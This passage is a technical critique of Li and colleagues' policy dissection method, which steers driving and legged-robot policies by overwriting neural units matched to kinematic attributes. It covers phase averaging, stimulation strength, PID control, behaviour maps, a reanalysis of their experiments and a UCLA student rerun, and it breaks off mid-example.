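Equation 7 uses an ordinary average, which is unreliable for angles. Suppose the phase difference is +170 degrees in one window and −170 degrees in the next. The signals are almost exactly opposed in both windows, but the two numbers average to 0, so $\rho$ is +1 and the stimulation pushes the attribute the wrong way. (This example, like the ones above, is not from Li and colleagues.)

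Subtracting the phases can also give the wrong difference, because software usually returns a phase between −180 and 180 degrees. If the unit's phase is 175 and the attribute's is −175, the signals are only 10 degrees apart, but subtraction gives 350. For that window alone, $\rho$ would be about −2.9, which is outside its intended range. A program can avoid this by adding or subtracting 360 degrees to bring each difference back between −180 and 180. Without this correction, the errors may cancel when the differences are averaged. The average difference equals the unit's average phase minus the attribute's. When each signal's phase is spread evenly round the cycle from window to window, both averages are close to 0, so $\rho$ is close to 1 whatever the true relationship.

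A circular mean solves both problems. It treats each phase difference $\theta_{d,n}$, in window $d$ of episode $n$, as an arrow of length 1, adds up the arrows, and takes the direction of the total:

$$\bar{p} = \arg \sum_{n}\sum_{d} e^{\sqrt{-1}\,\theta_{d,n}}.$$

Arrows at +170 and −170 degrees both point almost straight backwards. Their sum points exactly backwards, so the circular mean is 180 degrees and $\rho$ is correctly −1.

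The length of the total, divided by the number of arrows, also measures how consistent the phase difference is. For +170 and −170 degrees it is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. If a unit has no stable relationship to the attribute, its arrows point in all directions and mostly cancel, so the result is close to 0. An ordinary average can't distinguish such a unit from one that is perfectly in phase with the attribute, because differences spread evenly between −180 and 180 degrees also average to about 0.

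The published formula contains no circular mean. The released scripts may still handle the angles differently, so the averaging is worth checking there too.

### Choosing the strength

Li and colleagues usually choose $c$ by trial. They stimulate the unit with several values, watch what the agent does, and keep one that produces the behaviour they want. The trials also make a wrong sign easy to notice, because a car, for example, would speed up on the command to brake. The phase calculation therefore serves as a first guess. A larger $c$ makes up for a $\rho$ that is small but has the right sign, but if $\rho$ is exactly 0, no choice of $c$ helps and the person has to set $v$ directly.

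The resulting values can be large. A student project from the UCLA RL Course (2022) lists settings for the driving policy in which applying −8.5 or 7 to one unit makes the car change lanes in opposite directions, and applying −20 to another makes it brake. A tanh unit normally outputs only values between −1 and 1. If the program inserted these numbers before the tanh, all three outputs would be within two millionths of −1 or 1, and there would be no reason to choose −8.5 over −7. The choice of −8.5 therefore suggests that the numbers replace the output after the tanh, which also fits equation 8, where $v$ is the unit's output.

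On that reading, the stimulation is far stronger than any output the unit produces by itself. The unit's output normally stays between −1 and 1, so it can change by at most 2. Setting it to −20 puts it 19 to 21 below its normal output, which shifts the sums in the next layer roughly ten times as much as the unit could in ordinary driving.

A strong stimulation can make later units much less responsive to the policy's other signals. For example, a tanh unit in the next layer might have a summed input that normally varies between −0.5 and 0.5 as the road changes, so its output varies between −0.46 and 0.46. If a stimulation lowers the sum by 2, the output varies only between −0.99 and −0.91, and the unit responds less than a tenth as much to the road. If many units in the layer lose sensitivity in this way, the car may brake firmly but follow the lane badly. A smaller $c$ leaves more of the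 network able to adjust the movement, but the network may also cancel the stimulation. It makes sense to start the trials within the stimulated unit's normal range and to increase $c$ only as far as the behaviour requires.

### Letting a controller set the strength

A constant $v$ can make a robot turn, but it can't make the robot turn by 30 degrees and stop. For that, Li and colleagues replace the fixed $c$ with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller receives the error $e_t = \hat{s} - s_t$, which is the gap between the target value of the attribute and its current value, and computes a new magnitude at every step. In its usual form,

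$$c_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{\tau \le t} e_\tau\, \Delta t + K_D\, \frac{e_t - e_{t-1}}{\Delta t}.$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and the three constants $K$ set the weight of each term. The proportional term pushes harder the further the robot is from its target. The derivative term reduces the push when the error is shrinking quickly, which limits overshoot. The integral term grows for as long as an error remains, which is useful for a stimulated unit because an output of 0 may not be neutral. If the robot goes straight only when its turning unit is at 0.2, the integral term builds up until it supplies that 0.2.

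Li and colleagues used such a controller to make the four-legged ANYmal track a target heading by adjusting the yaw-rate unit. This fits equation 5, because the unit sets how fast the heading changes and the controller responds to the heading itself. However, the controller's output is no longer constant, so $f(v)$ changes from step to step and the heading no longer changes at a steady rate.

Feedback makes the exact strength less important, because the controller corrects stimulation that is too weak or too strong. But the sign becomes more important, because with the wrong sign every correction moves the robot further from its target, and the controller responds to the growing error by pushing harder in the wrong direction. Trial and error is still needed, now to tune the controller's three constants.

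### Negative values in tanh and ReLU units

Reducing an attribute usually requires moving the unit in the opposite direction from increasing it. A tanh unit can move either way because its output ranges from −1 to 1, and the next layer's weights were trained on both positive and negative values from it. Li and colleagues use this symmetry to control lane changes in both directions with one unit, since moving away from the left side of the road means moving towards the right.

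The tanh curve is symmetrical, but later layers add constants and the signals of other units, so for the whole network $f(-v)$ need not equal $-f(v)$. The values for the two lane changes, −8.5 and 7, are consistent with this, since a symmetrical response would call for values of equal size.

A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so forcing it to −5 gives the next layer an input that could not occur during training. The network still computes an action, but it was not trained to handle that input. The lowest normal value is 0, which switches the unit off and has no effect if the unit is already at 0. To reduce an attribute without leaving the normal range, one could find a unit with the opposite relationship to that attribute and raise it instead. Li and colleagues successfully steered a driving policy with ReLU units, though it reached its destination somewhat less often than the tanh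 version.

A moderate negative push can keep a tanh unit within its normal range, which is impossible for a ReLU unit. This advantage is smaller in practice if the program sets tanh units to values such as −20, which are outside that range.

### Ending a stimulation

In Li and colleagues' shared-control experiments, a person starts a behaviour by pressing a key, and the program overwrites the units assigned to that key. The behaviour ends when the person presses another key, which switches to a different behaviour, or when the stimulation has run for a preset time $T$. One key returns the agent to its default behaviour, with no units overwritten. In the driving program, this is the lane-following key.

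A preset duration is useful for a movement that should happen only once. Li and colleagues set the duration of the backflip by hand for the two-legged robot Cassie, which would otherwise keep flipping. A person may also be too slow to stop a fast movement at the right moment. For gradual changes such as braking, letting the person choose the duration is easier, since the right duration depends on the traffic.

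The driving network has no memory between steps, so on the first step after the stimulation ends, every unit again computes its output from the current observation. Any lasting effect comes from the changed state of the car. For example, a car that has braked to a halt is likely to pull away again once the braking unit is no longer stimulated, because the policy still acts as it was trained to.

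## Which units produce turning, braking, acceleration and other behaviours

Frequency matching pairs each kinematic attribute with a unit, but a person steering a car or robot needs commands such as "brake" or "jump". To create a command, the person describes the behaviour as changes in a few attributes, then stimulates the matched units together.

### From a behaviour to a set of units

Li and colleagues write a behaviour as $b_k$ and the attributes that change during it as $S_k$, a subset of all the recorded attributes. The matched units of those attributes form the set $M_k$. The stimulation-evoked map is the list of all such pairs,

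$$\{(M_k, b_k)\}, \qquad k = 1, \ldots, K,$$

where $K$ is the number of behaviours. A working map also needs a value for each unit, which this definition leaves out.

The search labels units only with measured quantities, and a person names the behaviour. Cassie's training rewarded it for moving forward, so its recordings are unlikely to contain a backflip. A person who knows what a backflip looks like decides that it amounts to more height, more pitch and more force at the knees. Two people may name the same stimulation differently. Li and colleagues disable one knee of Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, and call the result "hopping" in their paper, but it appears as "freeze red knee" in the key list in metadriverse's instructions.

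Describing a behaviour this way takes much less work than training a goal-conditioned policy to perform it, but the description is much cruder. It lists the attributes to raise or lower, but not the order in which to change them, although a backflip consists of pushing off, rotating and landing. If the units stay at constant values, the sequence has to come from the rest of the network and the physics of the body. The description doesn't cover the landing, so the policy has to recover its footing after the stimulation ends.

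### Braking, accelerating and changing lanes

The student project from the UCLA RL Course prints the map from the script that runs the released driving policy. Apart from two entries that the students added, it contains three behaviours:

| Command | Attribute | Layer | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Speed | 0 | 249 | −20 |
| Left lane change | Distance to the side of the road | 0 | 1 | −8.5 |
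| Right lane change | Distance to the side of the road | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Layer 0 is most likely the first hidden layer, since Li and colleagues label the two hidden layers of another policy 0 and 1. If so, both units normally compute their outputs directly from the observation, and stimulating them affects steering and throttle only through the 256 units of the second layer. According to metadriverse, the driving controls use the units identified by the released example dissection, so anyone can rerun it to check whether it selects units 249 and 1.

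Li and colleagues describe the braking unit as positively related to speed, so setting it to a negative value should slow the car. They report that the car slows gradually and stays in its lane. The driver decides only that the car should brake, and the rest of the network keeps steering. This is useful when an obstacle blocks the road or another vehicle cuts in, since training included neither situation.

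By the same reasoning, a positive value on unit 249 should make the car accelerate. This remains a prediction, because neither the released keys nor the recipes in the paper's appendix include the command. A driver would seldom need it, since the car tends to speed up by itself after braking. It might also have less effect than braking, because a policy that already uses most of the throttle can't add much more. In the closest published example, Li and colleagues move Cassie forward by stimulating units related to its forward (x-axis) movement.

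The search for lane-change units focused on those related to the car's distance from the sidewalk and from the solid yellow line. One unit serves both directions, since moving away from one side means moving towards the other. In the released map, a negative value on unit 1 moves the car left and a positive value moves it right. These signs are consistent with a unit whose output rises with distance from the left side or falls with distance from the right.

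The attribute measures position across the road, without reference to lanes. Holding unit 1 at a constant value pushes the car sideways for as long as the stimulation lasts, and the method doesn't stop the push at the centre of the next lane. The driver therefore has to press the lane-following key at about the right moment, and the policy then follows whichever lane the car is in.

The driving map also has no command for turning at a junction. The policy turns by itself to follow the checkpoints along its route. The driver can therefore choose a lane or slow down, but the route stays the same unless someone changes the checkpoints.

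### Turning a robot that cannot see

Turning matters more for the Unitree A1, the four-legged robot whose sensors measure only its own body. Its policy has four hidden layers of 256 units, so the search covers 1,024 candidates for each attribute. Li and colleagues turn the robot by stimulating a unit related to its yaw (the direction it faces) or its yaw rate. The sign of the stimulation value determines which way it turns. A person who sees a tree ahead can keep the robot turning until the way is clear, then press the key for moving forward.

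The A1 observes its yaw, yaw rate, pitch and roll (how far the body tips sideways), together with the angles and torques of its 12 joints, over the last three steps. A unit matched to yaw or yaw rate could therefore in principle be passing on a sensor reading. The speed unit that stops the robot can't be copying a speed reading, because speed is not among these 84 numbers. The network could still estimate speed from the way the joints move.

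The kind of turn depends on which attribute is chosen. Li and colleagues stimulate the yaw-rate unit to make Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, spin. To make it travel in a new direction, they stimulate two other units together, one related to its heading and one to its speed along the y-axis, which is at right angles to the direction it learned to run. They call this "moving up" or "moving down", which describes Ant's movement along the ground as seen from above.

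### Recipes for the other robots

The paper's appendix gives recipes for Ant and three two-legged robots. Two of these, Walker and BipedalWalker, are simple simulated figures that move only within a vertical plane, so they can't turn left or right. The third, Cassie, moves in three dimensions.

| Robot | Behaviour | Attributes of the stimulated units |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Stop | Speed along the x-axis |
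| Ant | Move up or down, seen from above | Speed along the y-axis and heading, with opposite values for the two directions |
| Ant | Spin | Yaw rate |
| Walker | Slow down | Velocity, with a negative value |
| Walker | Hop on one leg | Torque at the other leg's knee, with a negative value |
| BipedalWalker | Jump | Vertical speed |
| BipedalWalker | Front flip | Vertical speed and pitch |
| BipedalWalker | Stand up from a split | The torques of all its motors |
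| Cassie | Crouch or stand on tiptoe | Height of the body, lowered or raised |
| Cassie | Jump forward | Knee torque and forward speed or distance |
| Cassie | Change direction | Movement along the y-axis, or heading |
| Cassie | Backflip | Height, pitch and knee force |

BipedalWalker's front flip is the clearest example of building one behaviour from another. The unit for vertical speed makes the robot jump, and adding the pitch unit makes it rotate in the air. The flip also depends on larger torques, which Li and colleagues used when training this walker so that it could jump higher.

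Under its trained policy, the BipedalWalker robot often ends up in a split and can't stand up by itself. Stimulating the torque units makes it stand up and move forward again.

The effect of a stimulation also depends on the robot's posture at the start. Metadriverse recommends switching Cassie to tiptoe before a jump because it then jumps farther. The map has no entry for this sequence, and the person has to press the tiptoe key and then the jump key.

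These recipes come from demonstrations, which show that a behaviour is possible but not how often it succeeds. For Ant, Walker and BipedalWalker, Li and colleagues repeated the training five times and dissected only the best-performing policy. Weaker policies for the same robots might not respond as well.

### Side effects and how to correct them

Li and colleagues found that when the A1 robot brakes hard, its feet slow down before its body does, so it pitches forward and may roll over its front legs. They therefore stimulate a pitch unit together with the speed unit to hold the body back. Pitch is also the attribute that turns BipedalWalker's jump into a front flip.

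Li and colleagues warn that, even with the correction, the A1 may flip if a person stops it while it is walking down a small slope, because it is already pitching forward. Some participants who steered the robot didn't consider how the ground would affect its posture, and found it harder to work with than the car. Metadriverse also advises people not to let the robot run fast.

The recipe for Cassie's backflip raises the force at both knees, but Li and colleagues note that the knees may push with different force. If they do, the robot starts to roll sideways as it leaves the ground. Stimulating a roll-related unit can cancel the roll, which brings the number of attributes in the recipe to four. Li and colleagues also preset the duration of Cassie's jump, as they do for the backflip, so that one key press produces a single jump.

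Such corrections are hard to predict because the effects of two stimulations don't add up. If the two units are in the same layer, their changes add up in each weighted sum of the next layer, but the sum then passes through the tanh curve. For example, if the sum starts at 0 and each stimulation raises it by 1.5, either one alone raises the output to 0.91. Both together raise it only to 0.995, so the second adds less than a tenth of what it would alone. A value that works for jumping may be too weak once the pitch unit is also active, so a person has to test the combination.

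A combination can also fail because two of its attributes are matched to the same unit. If height and knee force shared a unit, the program could set that unit to only one value, and the person would need a different unit or a different description of the backflip.

### What a person still has to decide

The program finds a unit for each attribute and makes a first guess at the sign. The rest of the map depends on decisions that a person makes:

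- The attributes to record, including any needed for corrections, such as roll for the backflip.
- The attributes that describe a behaviour, and whether each should rise or fall.
- The strength and duration of each stimulation, unless a feedback controller sets the strength.
- Any corrections for side effects, which usually become apparent only when someone tries the behaviour.

The UCLA RL Course students wanted the car to slow down before changing lanes in heavy traffic, so they added two behaviours, each with a new key and a new entry in the map. Each entry sets unit 20 of layer 0 to −20 and unit 1 to the usual value for a left or right lane change. The students say the car slows first and then changes lanes. But the entries don't specify an order, and if the program applies an entry as written, it overwrites both units from the first step. Any delay before the lane change would have to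 come from how the car responds.

The students also used unit 20 for braking instead of unit 249, without giving a reason. Several units may be able to slow the car, but the students report no test of unit 20 alone. Stimulating only unit 20 and comparing the car's speed with a run that uses unit 249 would show whether unit 20 brakes the car.

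## The driving and walking experiments and what their numbers show

Li and colleagues measured the effect of stimulation in three tasks. A car had to drive on roads harder than its training roads, a four-legged robot had to walk through trees it couldn't see, and another four-legged robot had to turn to a set heading. In the driving and tree tasks, a person decided when to press each key, so those scores measure the person and the policy working together. The heading task ran without a person.

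### Driving among cones and broken-down cars

Li and colleagues trained driving policies on 50 maps with an average of two other cars and no obstacles. They tested the policies on 20 new maps with an average of six other cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles on the road. Five people with driving licences helped the policies in two ways. In a manual takeover, the person controlled the steering and throttle until the danger had passed. With stimulation, the person pressed a key to brake or change lanes, and the policy kept driving with the matched unit overwritten. For comparison, people also drove the whole route themselves, and the policies drove without help.

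The success rate is the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination. The cost is the number of time steps in which the car collides with something. The return is the total reward, which mostly reflects how far the car travelled. Human involvement is the number of time steps in which the person presses a key to stimulate a unit or operates the steering, throttle or brake.

Hitting a cone or another car doesn't end an episode, so a car can hit several obstacles and still count as a success. The cost is therefore a better guide to safety than the success rate. A cost of 10 could mean ten brief collisions or one second spent pushing against a barrier.

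| Network | Who drives | Success rate | Cost | Return | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Person alone | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.47 ± 0.24 | 357.21 ± 38.30 | 405.57 ± 94.79 |
| PPO | Policy alone | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 3.37 ± 2.01 | 234.81 ± 23.45 | none |
| PPO | Policy with manual takeover | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 352.99 ± 6.59 | 30.58 ± 0.18 |
| PPO | Policy with stimulation | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.08 | 359.67 ± 11.20 | 2.55 ± 0.35 |
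| SAC | Policy alone | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 5.75 ± 0.25 | 263.85 ± 34.74 | none |
| SAC | Policy with manual takeover | 0.90 ± 0.00 | 0.42 ± 0.32 | 342.00 ± 6.25 | 26.52 ± 1.58 |
| SAC | Policy with stimulation | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.14 | 353.19 ± 13.62 | 2.85 ± 0.22 |
| PPO with ReLU units | Policy with stimulation | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.35 ± 0.10 | 352.98 ± 7.35 | 4.65 ± 0.30 |
| PPO with six hidden layers | Policy with stimulation | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.02 | 334.09 ± 2.91 | 4.88 ± 1.17 |

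The figure after each ± is a standard deviation. It is calculated over five training runs with different random seeds when the policy drives alone, and over five people in the rows that involve people.

### How much of the gain comes from the person

The PPO policy's success rate rose from 0.75 to 0.95 when people could stimulate its units, but most of that gain didn't depend on stimulation. Letting a licensed driver take over manually at the right moment raised the rate to 0.92, without any search for matched units. Manual takeover therefore accounts for 17 of the 20 percentage points, which leaves at most 3 for using stimulation instead. For SAC, manual takeover accounts for 15 of the 20 points.

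The remaining 3 points for PPO are too few to separate from chance. If each of the five people drove each of the 20 maps once, each rate comes from 100 episodes, and the difference is three episodes. Treating the episodes as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100} + \frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{100}} \approx 0.035,$$

which is larger than the difference itself. The people also reached 0.95 when they drove alone, so stimulation brought the policy up to their own success rate and no higher.

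Practice could also affect the comparison. If the same five people drove under every condition, a driver who had met a broken-down car on one map would be ready for it the next time, and the later conditions would look better than they should. Li and colleagues don't report the order in which the conditions were tested.

Manual takeover and stimulation differ more clearly in cost, but the direction of the difference depends on the training algorithm. With PPO, the cost was 0.32 under manual takeover and 0.05 under stimulation, or about 32 and 5 collision steps per 100 episodes. With SAC, stimulation had the higher cost, at 0.80 compared with 0.42. Both differences are more than twice the standard error estimated from the spread between drivers. The reduction in collisions therefore applies only to the dissected PPO policy or policies, and the SAC results rule out a general claim that stimulation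 is safer than manual takeover.

Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The SAC policy's lane-change unit may move the car less precisely, so that it clips obstacles a person steering by hand would clear. People may also have stopped the stimulation too late. A record of the keys pressed before each collision would help distinguish the two explanations.

The PPO policy with stimulation also had a lower cost than people driving alone (0.05 against 0.47). This is the best evidence in the table that a person and the policy together can do better than either alone. The policy holds its lane steadily while the person spots the hazards. Some of the gap may come from the use of a keyboard, however. Li and colleagues used one for all their shared-control experiments. If people also used one when they drove alone, they had to steer in taps, and might have hit fewer things with a wheel and pedals.

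### What human involvement leaves out

Stimulation reduced human involvement much more clearly than it raised success. With PPO, the average number of steps with human input per episode fell from 30.58 under manual takeover to 2.55 under stimulation, a factor of 12. With SAC, it fell from 26.52 to 2.85, a factor of 9. At MetaDrive's default of ten steps a second, manual takeover required about 3 seconds of steering per episode and stimulation about a quarter of a second of key presses, compared with about 41 seconds of control for a person driving alone.

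These figures count interventions differently. A manual takeover counts for as long as it lasts, but a stimulation counts only while the person presses the key. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds behind a stopped car. Manual braking adds 30 steps to the count. With stimulation, a tap on the brake key adds about one step, even though the unit stays overwritten and changes the car's behaviour for the full three seconds.

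A fuller account would also report the number of steps on which a unit was overwritten. If that number were close to 30 for PPO, people would have intervened about as much as they did by hand. It could be higher, because a stimulated lane change might take longer than a manual one, or lower, because a policy might recover sooner after brief stimulation.

Human involvement counts only the use of the controls, though Li and colleagues present it as a measure of the human attention required. Someone who must notice a broken-down car in time has to watch the road throughout the episode, whichever way they intervene, so stimulation reduces the work of operating the controls far more than the work of watching the road.

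Part of the saving comes from how the keys work. A key that held the brake at a fixed value until the next press would also need only one or two steps of input, and no matched unit. Lane changes are harder to replace with such a key, because a fixed steering angle would turn the car in a circle. With a stimulated unit, the rest of the policy can straighten the car while the unit pushes it sideways. A comparison with simple brake and lane-change keys would show how much the network contributes beyond the convenience of a button. Li and colleagues also didn't have people steer through randomly chosen units, so the table can't show how much the frequency match contributed.

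### Other networks and the variation between training runs

Li and colleagues repeated the driving test with two other networks, one with ReLU units and one with six hidden layers, to see whether the method depends on the network's design. People using stimulation reached the destination in 88 per cent of episodes with the ReLU policy and 90 per cent with the six-layer policy. The six-layer network has 128 units per layer instead of 256, which keeps the total number of weights about the same but means the search for each attribute covers 768 candidate units instead of 512.

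The results support the claim that people could steer each of these policies to its destination in most episodes. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the method is invariant to network architecture and training algorithm. Both variants needed nearly twice as much human involvement as the original PPO policy, and their costs were 0.35 and 0.48, compared with 0.05 for the original. With stimulation, the six-layer policy hit things about as often as a person driving alone.

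The table also has no results for the ReLU and six-layer policies without a person or with manual takeover, so readers can't tell how much stimulation improved either variant. A success rate of 0.88 would be a large improvement if the policy reached 0.60 alone, but a small one if it reached 0.85.

Small gaps between networks are especially hard to interpret in this simulator, because training the same design twice can produce policies that drive quite differently. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) includes two independent sets of MetaDrive training runs with the same configuration. The two sets' catastrophic failure rates differed by 7.5 percentage points on easy roads, 6.8 on medium roads and 8.2 on hard roads. Across individual runs, the rate on hard roads ranged from 0 to 48 per cent, even though each figure came from 50 test episodes.

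That work used a different training method and a different definition of failure, so its figures give a sense of scale but can't serve as error bars for Li and colleagues' results. A gap of 5 or 7 points between a tanh policy and a ReLU policy could come from the random seed. A fair comparison of designs would need several trained networks of each kind, each dissected separately, because the unit that slows one network has no particular role in another.

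The comparison between manual takeover and stimulation avoids this problem if people steered the same network in both conditions. Li and colleagues describe five repetitions with five people, but do not say whether all five steered the same trained policy or each steered a different one.

### What the learning curves can show

Li and colleagues also examined when matched units appear during the driving policy's training. They dissected the finished PPO policy, took the units matched to speed and to distance from the side of the road, and traced both back through training. At each stage they plotted the frequency discrepancy between each unit and its attribute beside a measure of how well the car drove.

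The speed unit's discrepancy fell as the success rate rose, and both changed fastest between epochs 20 and 30. The side-distance unit's discrepancy fell along with the share of episodes in which the car left the road. Li and colleagues conclude that units specialised for these attributes emerge during training, and that their emergence correlates strongly with the policy's success.

Some fall in discrepancy is likely in any case, because the search picked units for their low final values. Suppose none of the 512 units had anything to do with speed, and their discrepancies drifted at random during training. The unit with the lowest discrepancy at the end would still tend to have had a higher one earlier. Rescaling the curve to run from 0 to 1 would then make even a small drift fill the whole plot.

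The discrepancy also depends on how the car moves. An early policy that swerves and crashes varies its speed differently from a later one that cruises along its lane, so the discrepancy between a unit and the speed can shrink even if the unit behaves as it did before. Most things about a policy change fastest when it is learning fastest, so a steep fall in discrepancy during a steep rise in success is weak evidence that the two are connected.

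The curves still have some value as a check. If the discrepancy had stayed level or risen while the car learned to drive, it would be hard to argue that training had shaped this unit to control speed. A stronger test would plot the same curve for every unit in the network, to show whether the matched units stand out. It would also stimulate the speed unit at several stages of training. If stimulating it slowed the car more as the success rate rose, that would support the conclusion much better than the discrepancy does.

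### Walking through trees without seeing them

The driving experiment can't separate the person's contribution from the method's very well, because the person could have driven the car unaided. But a person can steer the Unitree A1 robot only through its policy, because nobody can control the torques of 12 joints by hand many times a second.

Li and colleagues trained the robot to walk forward as fast as possible over open, bumpy ground. They then placed it in a simulated forest with trees at random positions and had people steer it by stimulating units for turning and speed. For comparison, they trained a second policy in the forest, giving it the same 84 body measurements and images from a depth camera, which records how far away things are. They ran each test five times, and five people took part in the runs with stimulation.

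| Policy | Reward | Distance moved forward |
|---|---|---|
| Body sensors only, alone | 18.23 ± 10.55 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |
| Body sensors only, with stimulation | 413.93 ± 93.33 | 16.94 ± 3.08 |
| Body sensors and depth camera, alone | 445.47 ± 190.85 | 18.64 ± 6.45 |

The robot travelled 2.6 times as far with stimulation as without it. Its distance without stimulation hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.04, probably because it walked into the same obstacle each time. Five runs are enough to establish the gain, at least for this forest, because the gain is so large compared with the spread.

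The comparison with the camera policy is less certain. Stimulation reached 91 per cent of the camera policy's average distance, and Li and colleagues call the two performances comparable. But the camera policy's distances varied so much that, with five runs, the true averages could differ by several units of distance in either direction. A person's eyes and judgement also guided the stimulated robot, while the camera policy relied on a depth camera. The result shows that a person can make up for the robot's missing sight by stimulating its neural units, but not that stimulation is as good as training the robot to see.

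A more direct test would have the same people steer a robot that also lacks a camera but uses the usual remedy, a goal-conditioned policy trained to follow turning commands. This would compare stimulation with that remedy while holding the person's contribution constant. Li and colleagues don't report how much people steered in this task, so it isn't clear whether they had to steer only at the trees or almost all the time.

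Some participants found the car easier to work with than the robot. Li and colleagues think this is probably because people who drive already know which lane to choose and when to stop. They suggest that people would cooperate better with the policy if they knew the task beforehand. If so, the average distance of 16.94 partly reflects the operators' inexperience with the robot, and people with more practice might do better.

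### Turning to a set heading

In the heading experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the human operator with PID controllers and compared two ways of steering one trained network. The network is a goal-conditioned policy for the ANYmal-C robot that takes a commanded yaw rate as an input. In the explicit method, a PID controller adjusts that command based on the difference between the robot's heading and the target. In the stimulation method, a PID controller receives the same heading error but sets the output of the unit matched to yaw rate, while the commanded yaw rate stays at 0.

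Both methods followed the changing target smoothly and with similar precision, though stimulation responded slightly more slowly to changes. Li and colleagues present the tracking errors in a plot and a video, without a numerical summary, so the claim of similar precision is a judgement from the shape of the curves.

The heading experiment is the best controlled of the three, because the robot, the network and the task are the same in both conditions and no human judgement affects the score. It also shows that a controller can use a single unit to reach a chosen angle and hold it. The other experiments leave this open, because pressing a key shows only that the unit produces a turn of some kind.

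The response may be slower because the explicit command, set at 0, still tells the network not to turn, and its other units may counteract the stimulated one. The PID controller's settings also affect how quickly a robot responds, and different settings might remove the delay or lengthen it. Metadriverse released the script that runs both methods, so these explanations would be easy to test.

The main limit on this result is that Li and colleagues had already rewarded the network for turning on command. To earn that reward, the network had to carry the commanded yaw rate from its input through its hidden layers to the legs. A unit that controls turning is therefore much less surprising here than in a network that never received commands. When the controller drives this unit, it may be acting on the same pathway that the command uses, at a later point.

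The experiment therefore shows only that the frequency match can find a useful turning unit where training has almost certainly created one. It doesn't show how precisely stimulation would steer the driving policy or the A1, whose policy has no command input. Repeating the test on a policy that had learned only to walk forward would be more informative. That policy would have no explicit command to compare stimulation with, but the tracking error alone would show whether stimulation still steers precisely.

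Cassie comes close to that test. According to metadriverse, Cassie's policy came from the same training code, with the forward command fixed at [1, 0, 0]. The network had inputs for commands, but their values never changed, so training didn't teach it to respond differently to different commands. Cassie still turns when a person stimulates its units, which is stronger evidence than the ANYmal result for the claim that useful turning units can arise without training on turning commands. Li and colleagues didn't measure how precisely it turns.

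### Cassie's obstacle course

Cassie's most elaborate task is a simulated parkour course that it can finish only by crouching, jumping and stepping sideways. In Li and colleagues' demonstration video, a person combines these stimulated behaviours to guide the robot through it.

The video shows that such a run is possible. Li and colleagues don't report how many attempts it took, how often the robot fell, or how other people did on the same course, so a reader can't tell whether the skill is dependable or a practised operator got lucky. But unlike the measured experiments, the run requires the robot to recover from one unusual movement in time to begin another. Anyone with the released policy and simulator can try the course, so collecting a success rate would be straightforward.

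### A student rerun of the driving policy

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these experiments. The closest is the UCLA class project whose brake and lane-change settings appear in the stimulation-evoked map above. In 2022, its students ran the released PPO driving policy on three maps, both on its own and with a person stimulating its units.

| Map | Return alone | Return with stimulation | Cost alone | Cost with stimulation |
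|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 345.505 | 438.050 | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | 297.871 | 341.361 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 431.896 | 439.840 | 1 | 0 |

The car reached its destination in all six runs, so stimulation made no difference to success on these maps, but it eliminated collisions. The students report that the unaided policy drove straight into marker barrels in one scene, and in another slowed a little before an obstacle and then got past by bumping into it. Both accounts fit Li and colleagues' finding that the policy alone can reach the destination and still have a high cost.

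The higher return probably reflects the same collisions as the cost, though the students treat it as a separate improvement. On map 1, the return differs by 92.5 and the cost by 17, or about 5.4 points of return for each collision step. The ratio on map 2 is also about 5.4. The reward function subtracts 5 for a crash, and a car that is hitting something also loses most of the reward for moving forward on that step. Together, these losses would account for nearly all of the difference in return on both maps.

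The project confirms that the released code works and that a person can use it to avoid obstacles, but it is a limited replication. The students made one run per condition on each map and did not compare the method with manual takeover, so their results cannot separate the effect of the person from the effect of the method. The original comparison with an unaided policy has the same limitation. The students also judged that braking before a lane change reduces the risk of a collision, but they published no collision counts for the two commands they added.

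The rerun was also connected to the original work. It was one of about thirty student projects that UCLA lists for its CS269 course, many of them also built on MetaDrive. The instructions in the course repository, *CS269 projects 2022fall* (2022), use Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou as the sample names for a team. Both co-wrote the policy dissection paper, and they probably helped to run the course.

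The students reused the published network and choice of units, so their results don't show whether the search would succeed again on a new policy. An independent replication would train several policies from scratch and dissect each one. People who don't know the expected result would then drive both with manual takeover and with stimulation, in random order.

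## Whether a matched unit causes the behaviour

Li and colleagues conclude from their driving experiment that policy dissection finds "not only the correlation but causality" between a unit's output and the car's movement. Their evidence is that the car brakes or changes lanes when a person stimulates the matched units. This shows that those units can affect how the car moves, but not that frequency matching is a good way to find such units, because other units might have worked as well or better.

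To settle that, someone would have to stimulate units the search passed over and find that doing so steers the car less well. Li and colleagues report no such comparison in the paper or its appendix. They don't try units picked at random, those that correlate best with speed step by step, or those picked by their gradients, which measure how much a small change in a unit would change the action.

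### What the demonstrations establish

Overwriting a unit changes nothing else directly, so any immediate change in the action comes from the override. Chance does not plausibly explain the robot's progress in the tree task or its tracking in the heading task.

However, moving the agent is an easy test to pass. The driving policy's action is only two numbers, and forcing almost any unit far from its usual output will shift both. If a high value raises the throttle, a low value will often reduce it. Someone who can try both signs and several strengths could probably slow the car with many of the 512 units.

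The car stays in its lane when it brakes, which is more informative than the braking alone, because activating a random unit might slow the car just as much but also make it swerve. Without trials of other units, though, it isn't clear how unusual it is for a unit to slow the car without turning it.

### Units that report speed and units that change it

The driving policy receives speed and distance to the side of the road as inputs, so the search could select a unit that simply passes one of them on. Because the search looks for units that resemble an attribute, a unit that copies it exactly has an advantage, but stimulating that unit can have the wrong effect.

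A simple model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a policy tries to hold 10 metres per second, and its throttle is four times the gap between 10 and the output $z$ of a unit that reports the speed $s$. If air resistance equals $s$ in suitable units, the car settles at the speed where the two forces balance:

$$4(10 - z) = s.$$

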